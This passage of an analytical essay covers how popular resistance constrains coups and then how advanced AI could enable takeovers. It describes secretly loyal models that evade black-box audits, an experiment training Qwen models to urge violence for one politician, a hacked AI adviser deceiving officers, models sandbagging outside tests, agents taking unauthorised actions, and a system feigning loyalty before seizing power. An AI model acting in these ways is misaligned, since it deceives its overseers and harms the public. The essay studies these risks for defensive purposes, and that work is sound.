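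Chenoweth told the Harvard podcast PolicyCast that there is no evidence that non-violent protests succeed on their own. Popular resistance also includes strikes, boycotts and refusing to pay taxes or obey orders, which deprive a government of things it needs. Strikes will be less effective, though, if machines can do the strikers' work.

In October 2000, after Slobodan Milošević refused to accept defeat in the Yugoslav presidential election, striking coal miners threatened Serbia's electricity supply and crowds converged on Belgrade. Police ignored an order to fire. Some later explained they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

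The larger a protest, the more likely it is to include someone an officer knows well. Suppose an officer has 50 relatives and close friends, each as likely as anyone else in the country to join. If 0.1 per cent of the population turns out, the chance that at least one of the 50 takes part is about 5 per cent. It rises to 48 per cent if 1.3 per cent turn out, and to 83 per cent if 3.5 per cent do. Rulers can lower these odds by bringing in forces from distant provinces or abroad, as Bahrain did with Saudi troops in 2011.

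### Counting campaigns

Chenoweth and Stephan tested their account on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each involved at least 1,000 people and sought a drastic change, such as removing a government or ending an occupation. A campaign counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak, so India's independence movement counts as a partial success. They first reported success rates of 53 per cent for non-violent campaigns and 26 per cent for violent ones in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), an article with the same title as their later book.

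*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 325 relied overwhelmingly on non-violent methods. The table covers the 565 campaigns that had ended.

| Outcome | Non-violent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Other researchers doubt that non-violence explains the difference. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) reran the book's statistical models. The two fullest models could use only 134 of the 323 campaigns. The non-violent advantage was weakly significant in one and not significant in the other. On average, adding a single failed non-violent campaign was enough to overturn the main finding. Dworschak thinks the data probably omit such campaigns, because a peaceful movement that fails early attracts less attention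 than a failed armed rising.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* They argue that Chenoweth and Stephan's book misreported some results and that the data do not clearly support a large advantage for non-violence. They add that this is not evidence that non-violence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026 and defended their conclusion in an August working paper, which Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists as *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*.

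For a group planning to seize power, how often peaceful resistance succeeds matters more than how it compares with armed revolt. If one failed campaign went unrecorded for every four campaigns Chenoweth counted, the success rate would be about 41 per cent instead of 51. Most of these campaigns challenged established governments, while Kapp's opponents faced a usurper who had been in Berlin for a few days. The overall rate may therefore understate how vulnerable a new and illegal government is.

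### The 3.5 per cent rule

In a 2013 talk at TEDxBoulder, Chenoweth introduced the "3.5% rule", the claim that every government challenged by more than 3.5 per cent of its population has given way or collapsed. Activists have treated the figure as a target ever since. In the United States, it would be nearly 12 million people.

Chenoweth has since weakened the 3.5 per cent rule. Harvard Magazine names two movements, in Bahrain and Brunei, that failed after passing the threshold. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) puts peak participation in Bahrain at over 6 per cent and describes the rule as a tendency rather than a law. Most successful movements never reached 3.5 per cent.

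Large crowds are also partly a result of success, since cautious people join once the ruler seems to be losing. The people in the streets are usually a small part of a movement's wider support, according to Chenoweth, as quoted by the activist library Commons Library. A ruler who used a blackout to keep turnout at 3 per cent would therefore not be safe, because people who stayed at home could still refuse to work or obey orders.

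### Why fewer campaigns succeed

Non-violent campaigns succeeded 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time from 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, succeeding 8 per cent of the time. At its peak, the average non-violent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010.

One group of explanations concerns how governments have refined repression. According to Peace Science Digest's summary of Chenoweth's account, they keep elites loyal, infiltrate and divide opposition movements, and defend their claim to be legitimate. In the Epicenter interview *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth said that regimes had caught up with whatever advantage the internet once gave activists.

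Movements have also come to rely more on street demonstrations and less on strikes. They organise more through social media, which brings people out quickly but makes them easier to watch. More than half of the non-violent movements of the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades, and street fighting gives police an excuse to attack peaceful protesters too.

In 2020 Chenoweth found changes in the movements the more convincing explanation. By 2025 the emphasis had shifted to fewer defections, especially from the security forces, as rulers purged officers whose loyalty they doubted and trained the rest not to sympathise with crowds. The two explanations overlap, because smaller crowds also give officers fewer reasons to defect.

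The number of new non-violent campaigns also rose, from 60 in the 2000s to 96 in the 2010s. If social media makes it easier to start a campaign, more weak ones will begin, and the success rate will fall even if governments are no harder to overthrow. Chenoweth considered and rejected this kind of statistical explanation for the decline, partly because violent campaigns had become rarer and their success rate had fallen too. But violent groups lost much of their foreign support when the Cold War ended, so their failures are weak evidence about non-violent campaigns.

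### The Russian protests of 2011

Online organising makes protests larger, though it may make movements weaker. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied the demonstrations against fraud in Russia's parliamentary elections of December 2011. Of the 625 cities they examined, 133 had a protest on the first weekend after the vote.

Cities with many users of VK, Russia's largest social network, might have protested more for other reasons, so the researchers looked for chance differences in use. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 among students at his university in St Petersburg, and it spread early to their home towns. Some cities happened to send more students there in Durov's years than just before or after, and those cities still had more VK users in 2011. Where chance gave a city 10 per cent more users, a protest was 4.6 percentage points more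 likely and 19 per cent more people took part. Cities with many VK users in 2011 had not protested more than others before VK existed.

Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK mainly helped already angry people to coordinate, rather than turning people against the government. Support for the ruling party was higher where more people used VK, and most political posts on the site were neutral or friendly to the government.

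Their comparison of VK with Facebook supports this conclusion. News of the fraud circulated on both networks, but people can coordinate more easily if they all use the same one. The researchers measured how divided each city was by the probability that two random users belonged to different networks. If 90 per cent of a city's users are on VK and 10 per cent on Facebook, the figure is

$$1 - (0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.18$$

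An index of how evenly users are divided between services is 0.32 when the split is 80 to 20. In cities with more than 100,000 people, an increase of 0.13 in this index was associated with 37 per cent fewer protesters. This is a correlation, and divided cities may differ in other ways. If the division itself reduced protest, a government or the owner of a service could weaken opponents by driving some of them onto another service, without cutting anyone off.

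Enikolopov and colleagues warn that the protests took the government by surprise. Russia's security service asked Durov to close opposition groups on VK, and he refused. Vladimir Putin still won the presidency in March 2012, and the police went on obeying him. By 2014 Durov had lost control of VK to owners on better terms with the Kremlin.

### Protest on a censored network

China's government had far more control over its networks, but protests spread through them anyway. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) combined 13.2 billion posts on Weibo, a Twitter-like service that opened in August 2009, with reports of protests and strikes from 2006 to 2017. They measured the connection between two cities using how often users in one reposted messages from the other on subjects unrelated to protests or strikes. They tested whether protests spread more between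 connected cities after Weibo opened than before.

Weibo's effect on the spread of events equalled 34 per cent of the average chance of a protest and 21 per cent of the average chance of a strike. Qin and colleagues simulated 2013 with and without Weibo to estimate the national effect.

| Largest wave of protests in one week, 2013 | Without Weibo | With Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year | 11 cities, with 6% of the population | 28 cities, with 15% |
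| One year in twenty | At least 15 cities, with 8% | At least 40 cities, with 22% |

These percentages count everyone living in a city that had a protest, so the number of protesters was far smaller.

Weibo posts hardly ever helped people to organise. In a random sample of 1,000 posts about protests, only two gave a time and place. But 164 discussed what had caused the protest, and users reposted them 3,389 times. Staff of the China Labour Bulletin, a workers' rights group, said that strikers usually arranged the details by private message and used Weibo to attract attention. China Labour Bulletin's *The proliferation of online organising tools used by China's workers* describes a case in which a post about detained workers drew 1.81 million views and police released the workers the same night.

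King, Pan and Roberts found that censors deleted calls to gather but left many complaints alone. Qin and colleagues' results reveal a weakness in this strategy, because reading that people elsewhere are protesting can be enough to make others think protesting is safe. Censors could delete the complaints too, but the government would then lose an easy way of learning about corrupt officials and unpopular policies.

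None of these waves endangered the Communist Party. Protests mostly spread to other protests about the same cause, and Weibo's effect weakened as a wave grew, perhaps because repression increased. The posts date from 2009 to 2013, before the government tightened its control further.

### Organising through churches, unions and leaflets

Solidarity, Poland's independent trade union, organised against a state that controlled the telephones and the press. When shipyard workers in Gdańsk went on strike in August 1980, the authorities cut the city's phone lines to the rest of the country. Delegates from other factories travelled to the shipyard, and the strikers made restoring the lines a condition of talks. By 1981 about 10 million people, more than a quarter of the population, had joined the union.

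On 13 December 1981 the Polish army imposed martial law. It cut telephones across the country, interned thousands of activists and broke strikes by force. Open resistance collapsed within weeks, but underground newspapers and Catholic parishes kept the Solidarity movement alive. Strikes in 1988 led to negotiations, and Solidarity won the election of June 1989. The blackout and the arrests had prolonged the government's rule by more than seven years. Solidarity's success also depended on Moscow no longer being willing to send troops to save Poland's rulers.

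In East Germany, where most homes had no telephone, weekly prayers at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig gave people a regular time and place to meet. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched from the city's churches, although the Stasi had informants in the congregations. Activists had handed out thousands of leaflets asking for calm, and the police held back.

Face-to-face organising also worked during a modern internet blackout. After Sudanese forces killed more than 100 protesters in Khartoum on 3 June 2019, the generals cut off most of the country's internet. Neighbourhood committees publicised protests by leaflet, text message and loudspeaker, and on 30 June huge crowds marched in several cities. Within days the generals agreed to share power with civilians, though they seized full power in a coup in 2021.

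These cases are famous partly because people won something. Chinese students in 1989 and Burmese protesters in 1988 also organised largely face to face, and soldiers crushed both movements. People can coordinate through churches and unions instead of a network, but that does not guarantee that soldiers will refuse to shoot.

### Tufekci's argument and the youth uprisings

In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that slow organising, besides producing a crowd, teaches people in a movement to make decisions together and to trust one another. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington had to arrange buses, food and speakers for about 250,000 people, and they drew on experience from years of boycotts and sit-ins. Harvard Magazine gives a similar account of James Lawson, who trained volunteers for the Nashville sit-ins and spent months listening to people in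 their homes before planning an action.

Social media lets a movement gather a crowd without first building an organisation. The 2013 protests in Istanbul's Gezi Park drew a huge crowd within days, but when the government offered talks, the protesters had no agreed way to choose who should speak for them. Tufekci calls the resulting inability to change tactics or settle demands a "tactical freeze". She adds that a large crowd now worries a government less than it did at the time of the 1963 March on Washington, because it no longer shows that organisers spent months preparing.

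Kenya's protests of June 2024 fit her argument well. Young people organised against a tax bill on TikTok and X, and described themselves as leaderless. After crowds broke into parliament, President William Ruto withdrew the bill. He then dismissed most of his cabinet, gave several posts to allies of the main opposition leader, and stayed in office. In Madagascar in 2025, protesters helped bring down the president, but an army colonel took his place. The protesters who brought down Nepal's government used the chat service Discord to discuss who should lead next, and their preferred candidate became interim prime minister. This suggests that a quickly assembled movement can sometimes agree on a demand.

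Bangladesh is a harder case for Tufekci's theory. In July 2024 students protesting against quotas for government jobs had coordinators at universities across the country. On 18 July the government cut the internet and soon imposed a curfew, while police killed hundreds of people. The protests died down for several days. Mobile internet returned on 28 July, and a week later the coordinators called on people to stop paying taxes and bills and to stay away from work. On 5 August the army would not fire on the crowds marching into Dhaka, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India. Nobody can say how much the blackout contributed to the lull, because the curfew, the killings and a court ruling that cut the quotas came within the same few days.

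The students were organised well enough to remove a government but had much less success in replacing it. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, founded in 1978, easily won the February 2026 election, while the party that student leaders had set up took only a handful of seats.

Movements that start online can also build organisations later. Péter Magyar became famous in Hungary through a YouTube interview, and his supporters then formed more than 2,500 local groups. In Serbia, students who began protesting after a station roof collapsed in November 2024 made decisions in faculty assemblies and walked from town to town to reach people who got their news from pro-government television. An independent count put a March 2025 rally in Belgrade at about 300,000 people, more than 4 per cent of the population, yet President Aleksandar Vučić was still in office at the end of the year. The protesters were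 not then demanding his removal, so the rally is not a clear exception to the 3.5 per cent rule, but it shows that good organisation and a very large crowd may still fail to cause defection.

### Whether control of networks stops resistance

Control of networks has seldom prevented resistance by itself. Where a long period of quiet followed a blackout, as in Poland and in Iran in 2026, soldiers and police were also arresting or shooting people. In Myanmar, years of blackouts, arrests and shootings have not ended resistance. There is better evidence that control of networks delays resistance, although the delays in Poland and Bangladesh had several causes.

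How useful a delay is depends on who gains it. A junta can use two weeks to arrest organisers, replace commanders whose loyalty is in doubt and persuade officials that the outcome is settled. Two weeks would do little for a platform owner with no police, because the engineers, clerks and bank staff the owner depends on could still refuse to cooperate afterwards.

Resistance also changes form when people lose the network. They rely on places where they already meet, such as workplaces, campuses and places of worship. Staying away from work is easier to arrange than a march, because people need to know only the date, and everyone can then see the closed shops and empty offices. Resistance may also turn violent, as it did during India's local blackouts.

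Quietly manipulating a network might suppress protest better than shutting it down, which angers people and shows them that the government is afraid. The network's owner could hide news of strikes in other cities and scatter activists across services. The Russian and Chinese studies suggest that both steps would reduce protest, but neither tested them.

Movements will also be more vulnerable to either method if they rely on platforms instead of older organisations. Polish strikers could manage without telephones in 1980 because they worked in the same shipyards and attended the same churches. People who know one another only through a group chat would have to find each other before they could organise without it.

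## Whether AI could replace the soldiers and officials a takeover needs

Control of communications may delay resistance and keep some officers neutral, but someone still has to arrest the ministers and later collect the taxes. Plotters have always relied on people for this, and those people can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argued in April 2025 that sufficiently advanced AI would let a small group, or even one person, seize power without them, including in an established democracy. They worry most about takeovers by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI.

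"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) considers AI systems that outperform top human experts at hacking, planning and weapons design, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. It acknowledges that the systems of 2025 fell far short of this. With these more capable systems, it argues, a small group could seize power by using machines that openly obey one person, machines that do so secretly, or a large lead in access to the best AI.

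### Machines that obey one person

An AI system has singular loyalty if its makers openly build it to obey one person or small group rather than the law or an office. Human soldiers can't be built that way. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, so a president planning a self-coup would get little help from them. He thinks current law might allow the robots that replaced them to be programmed to follow the president's instructions.

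A leader could end up with robot soldiers that obey illegal orders without having planned a coup. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival state. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow his orders. The engineers train them to obey both him and the law without settling which takes priority, so the robots sometimes obey him when his orders are illegal.

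In a civilian version, a popular president replaces government staff with AI systems that make only minimal legal checks. Cheap AI labour would also let that president exercise powers that governments leave unused for lack of staff, for instance to enforce minor laws against every known opponent.

Engineers could train the robots to refuse illegal orders, but Davidson and colleagues argue that it is hard to specify which orders those are. Commanders have real authority, and in a constitutional crisis a president and a court may disagree about what the law requires. A robot also knows less about current events than a soldier does and is easier to deceive. A leader with enough computing power could search privately for a legal argument that the robots accepted, even a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously.

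Replacing even some soldiers and officials with machines would make a takeover easier. Suppose an order to surround parliament must pass through eight officers, each with an independent 25 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. The order gets through about 10 per cent of the time. If obedient machines replace six of the officers, that rises to about 56 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but the plotter would have fewer people to win over.

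A plotter may not need to control most military AI systems. Davidson told AXRP that 10 per cent could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a crisis. Small human forces have won in the same way while the rest of the army waited. Ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981, according to a history of coups that Davidson and colleagues cite. A rule that military AI must stay out of constitutional disputes, even if intended as a safeguard, could help whoever controlled the few systems that ignored it.

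### Why strikes might lose their force

The general strike against Kapp worked because he could not replace 12 million workers. Davidson and colleagues think a ruler with advanced AI could replace striking workers. If machines kept the trains, power stations and tax offices running, strikers would lose their wages without doing the ruler much harm. The ruler could later replace loyal supporters too, leaving them with nothing to bargain with.

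They also expect AI to weaken governments' financial reasons for treating citizens well. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable than those that depend on their citizens' taxes, and a government that could rely on taxes from AI companies might become less accountable too.

Strikes would still work against a takeover in 2026. AI agents can do a good deal of office work, so a regime might keep some payment or benefits systems running without their usual staff, but ports, hospitals and power lines need people on site. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, though they accept that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

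Machines also need people to repair them, fuel them and make spare parts, but AI able to do physical work could eventually do those jobs too. Until then, replacing most workers gives a ruler only limited protection against the rest refusing to work. For example, a railway that uses AI for signalling and timetables still stops if nobody will mend the track.

The Kapp Putsch lasted four days, so AI replacements for striking workers would have to be in place when the strike began. An elected leader could spend years automating public services for ordinary reasons and later find that strikes no longer disrupted them, but a faction that had just seized power in a coup would have to rely on whatever mix of people and machines was already there.

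### Hidden loyalties and whether audits find them

Davidson and colleagues think that the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to plant a secret loyalty, which makes an AI system work for them while it appears to serve its users. When human researchers build the system, planting one takes a lot of technical work, and co-workers would probably notice. Once AI systems do the research, an executive could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it on to the next, and a later one might run weapons or government offices. An army could test the system it bought carefully and still be too late, because the systems that built it were already disloyal.

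No such chain of systems is known to exist, but Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a much simpler version and tried to detect it. They trained freely available Qwen models of three sizes on 60,237 invented conversations. The models learned to urge users towards violence or sabotage, but only if a user held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. They did so in about 70 per cent of new conversations of that kind, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations involving a different politician.

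The researchers then tried to uncover the loyalty only by talking to the models, as an outside auditor might. They used five methods, such as asking directly or writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, and collected 30 answers for each method and model. It did not help them to know that the model might have a secret loyalty, or what sort of conversation triggered it. Some methods worked once the questions named the politician, but the best revealed the loyalty in only 17 per cent of answers.

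An auditor could also test every suspect in turn. With 50 politicians, 100 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, this would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such searches too expensive for even a moderately broad list. A government could probably afford 100,000 conversations, but it would not know whether the list included the right trigger.

Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and had another AI model rate 100 random samples by how worrying they were. When harmful conversations made up an eighth of the data, five of the seven samples with the worst rating were harmful. When they made up about 3 per cent, one of the three samples with the worst rating was harmful, which would still be enough to start an investigation. Diluting the data did not remove the loyalty, which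 appeared in 55 to 65 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it.

In an earlier auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues, too, teams that could search the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only talk to the model did not.

The company holds the data, and the executive whom Davidson and colleagues worry about can influence who sees it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to get the training data, the code and the history of changes to the code. This access might not be enough against a skilled attacker, because researchers have passed traits from one model to another through data that looks harmless.

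The experiment is weak evidence about more sophisticated loyalties, because the samples were small and urging a stranger towards violence is far simpler than secretly steering a ministry. It is somewhat reassuring that the loyalty took roughly 60,000 training examples, while Lamerton and Roger could teach a model to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase with fewer than 1,000. A more flexible loyalty might need even more training and leave more evidence, unless more capable models can learn it from fewer examples.

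### Autonomous forces so far

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways in which AI could give a plotter military force, and propose a rule against each.

| Route to military force | What has to happen first | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that openly obey one commander | The army deploys fully autonomous weapons widely | No single person can direct enough of them for a coup |
| Robots with a secret loyalty | The same, and audits miss the loyalty | The army uses AI from several independent developers |
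| Hacking the robots | The same, and the attacker's AI is far ahead of the defenders' | Defenders use the best hacking systems first, to repair critical networks |
| Secretly building a private force | AI can design and make weapons almost without human workers | Several government bodies oversee weapons research |

Three of the routes depend on armies replacing soldiers, and armies have been slower to do this than to buy drones. American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban weapons that select their own targets. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

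In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and aerial drones. People operated the machines remotely, which kept infantry out of danger but still left humans who could refuse an order. In a takeover, operators could likewise refuse to surround their own parliament.

Davidson and colleagues have two replies to the objection that adoption will be slow. They expect AI to speed up weapons research so much that an army which waited would risk defeat, and they think officials will find it easy to dismiss the danger of a coup as speculation. They also point out that a plotter needs only a few battalions if the rest of the army stays out of it. The war in Ukraine partly supports the first reply, since it has pushed armies towards unmanned weapons very quickly, but it does not yet show that armies will give up human operators.

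Today's military AI would be dangerous without human operators. According to Davidson and colleagues, it is designed only to follow instructions, and the operator is responsible for checking that an order is legal. If an army removed the operator without changing the design, nobody would make that check.

Hacking all the weapons is also easier if they are similar. Suppose a hacker must break into ten kinds of robot and has an 80 per cent chance with each. If different teams designed them independently, the chance of getting into all ten is about 11 per cent. If one company's AI designed them all in a hurry and repeated the same flaw, the chance is 80 per cent.

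### Competition between AI developers

Davidson and colleagues fear that a few people will have far better AI than everyone else, including the rival parties, courts and newspapers that could keep a would-be ruler in check if their AI were equally good. They expect rising costs to drive developers out, and governments may merge the remaining projects for security reasons. AI that improves AI could also turn a small lead into a large one. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three recent years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research.

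At the leading company, security rules might stop most employees, but not the chief executive, from using the strongest systems. The executive, or an official with similar access, could also make a system perform badly in outside tests to hide its abilities.

Critics can answer that several companies compete and that the others catch up with the leader. Davidson and colleagues accept that this lowers the risk, and they note that the number of groups training models near the frontier has grown since 2020. But they expect that number to fall again. They also warn that different weapons suppliers may all depend on the same leading model, so an army that bought from five companies could still have a single point of failure.

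Evidence from 2026 suggests that, at least in hacking, the best closed models have only a short lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it measured in 2025. The comparison did not show whether open models would keep up with the larger advances that closed models made later in 2026.

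A lead of a few months in AI would be long enough for a coup, which may last one night, but would not let anyone rule indefinitely. Plotters would have to recognise their advantage and use it before rivals or security services caught up. A president with a loyal army could do that far more easily than a company executive with only a good AI model.

### The compromised adviser

Better AI could also help plotters who rely on human soldiers. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, most of an army's officers depend on the same AI product for strategic advice because it is better than its competitors. Some senior officers decide that the civilian government is endangering the country. A few of them have clearance to use the most advanced hacking systems, and they break into the AI adviser. They use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support in the army and has already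 succeeded. The plotters occupy the key buildings, and nobody in the army puts up serious opposition.

The scenario relies on Singh's theory that officers back the side they expect to win. Unlike a captured radio station, an AI adviser could answer each officer's doubts, invent reports from neighbouring units, and hide messages from the ministry. Officers who knew their colleagues used the same adviser could also guess that the others had received the same news. This would give the adviser some of a broadcast's power to coordinate officers, which private messages normally lack.

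However, officers can still call one another. One conversation with a commander who had never heard of the coup could expose the lie, so the plotters would have to cut the phones as well or finish before officers checked with one another. A suspicious officer would also learn little from the adviser, because a weak plot with good hackers could produce the same message as a strong one. The deception would therefore work best on an army that had never considered the possibility.

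The plotters in this scenario also have soldiers to occupy the buildings. Davidson and colleagues treat control of information as an aid to a coup, used alongside force or legal authority. They list extremely powerful persuasion, which might convince people to hand over the government, among the routes they did not analyse, and they make no claim about its plausibility. Their report therefore supports the weak claim that control of communications reduces the number of people a plot needs, but not the strong claim that such control is enough on its own.

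### How well AI can break into networks

The hacking in the scenario looks much more feasible than it did in April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberate way in. The target was a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password for the company's research systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

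AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Without being told how to proceed, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. An intruder with administrator control of a real network could usually change the software on it, which might include an AI adviser.

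The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping hackers. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A mistake in its set-up also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though they had no passwords for them.

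The NCSC's Peter Haigh, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Haigh also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations unaided. He expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027, Diario TI reports.

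Tests on real products show similar results but clearer limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the company's hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory are also increasing. The NCSC counted more reported attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were still offline a week after an AI-enabled attack. It also reports a US National Security Agency warning that discoveries by AI companies threaten the encryption protecting sensitive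 government information. Forged orders would be much more convincing if plotters could send them through a channel that officers believed to be secure.

Military networks are harder targets than AISI's imaginary company, because armies keep the most sensitive ones off the internet and employ people to monitor them. These defences protect an army much better from outsiders than from its own officers. The models accidentally started inside Zero Energy, which was a flaw in the test, but an officer who already has access to a military network would start from a similar position. The results therefore make the compromised adviser more plausible as a tool for a military faction than for a platform owner or a foreign hacker.

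### Rules that tell AI systems to refuse

AI developers write rules and train their models to follow them. Davidson and colleagues want these rules to require AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get round a company's security or insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. They want similar terms in contracts with governments.

Anthropic's rules come closest to this. One of the few absolute prohibitions in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 is on helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Anthropic gives much the same reason as Davidson and colleagues. It wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have needed, and to refuse even when the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider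 whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still hold whoever holds it to account, and whether the action depends on secrecy.

OpenAI uses broader terms. Its 2018 charter commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The September 2025 version of its Model Spec, the equivalent of Anthropic's constitution, ruled out using its models for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic life.

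Rules like these matter only if the plotters have to use a model that follows them. Companies have versions of their models without the usual safeguards, like those that AISI tested on Zero Energy. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but does not fully fit some of its specialised ones. People can also trick a well-trained model. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for getting past the best-defended systems.

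Even a faithful model may not detect a coup, because many of the steps look like ordinary work. People look for flaws in a network to repair it as well as to attack it, and a legal memo on emergency powers may be harmless. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to record how people use their systems and to look for patterns across many sessions.

Unreliable AI is a problem for plotters too. AISI reported in 2026 that AI agents in a routine test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A general who staged a coup with systems like that could not be sure they would stop when told. Davidson and colleagues add that a system that only pretended to be loyal might help a plotter win and then take power itself.

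Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, because some people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. They also argue that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own.

A dispute in February 2026 tested that argument. The US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night and said that it contained similar limits. The government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could switch to another supplier. Competition between suppliers makes it harder for a secret loyalty built into one company's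 models to spread through an army, but it also makes it easier for a president who wants obedient machines to find a company willing to supply them.
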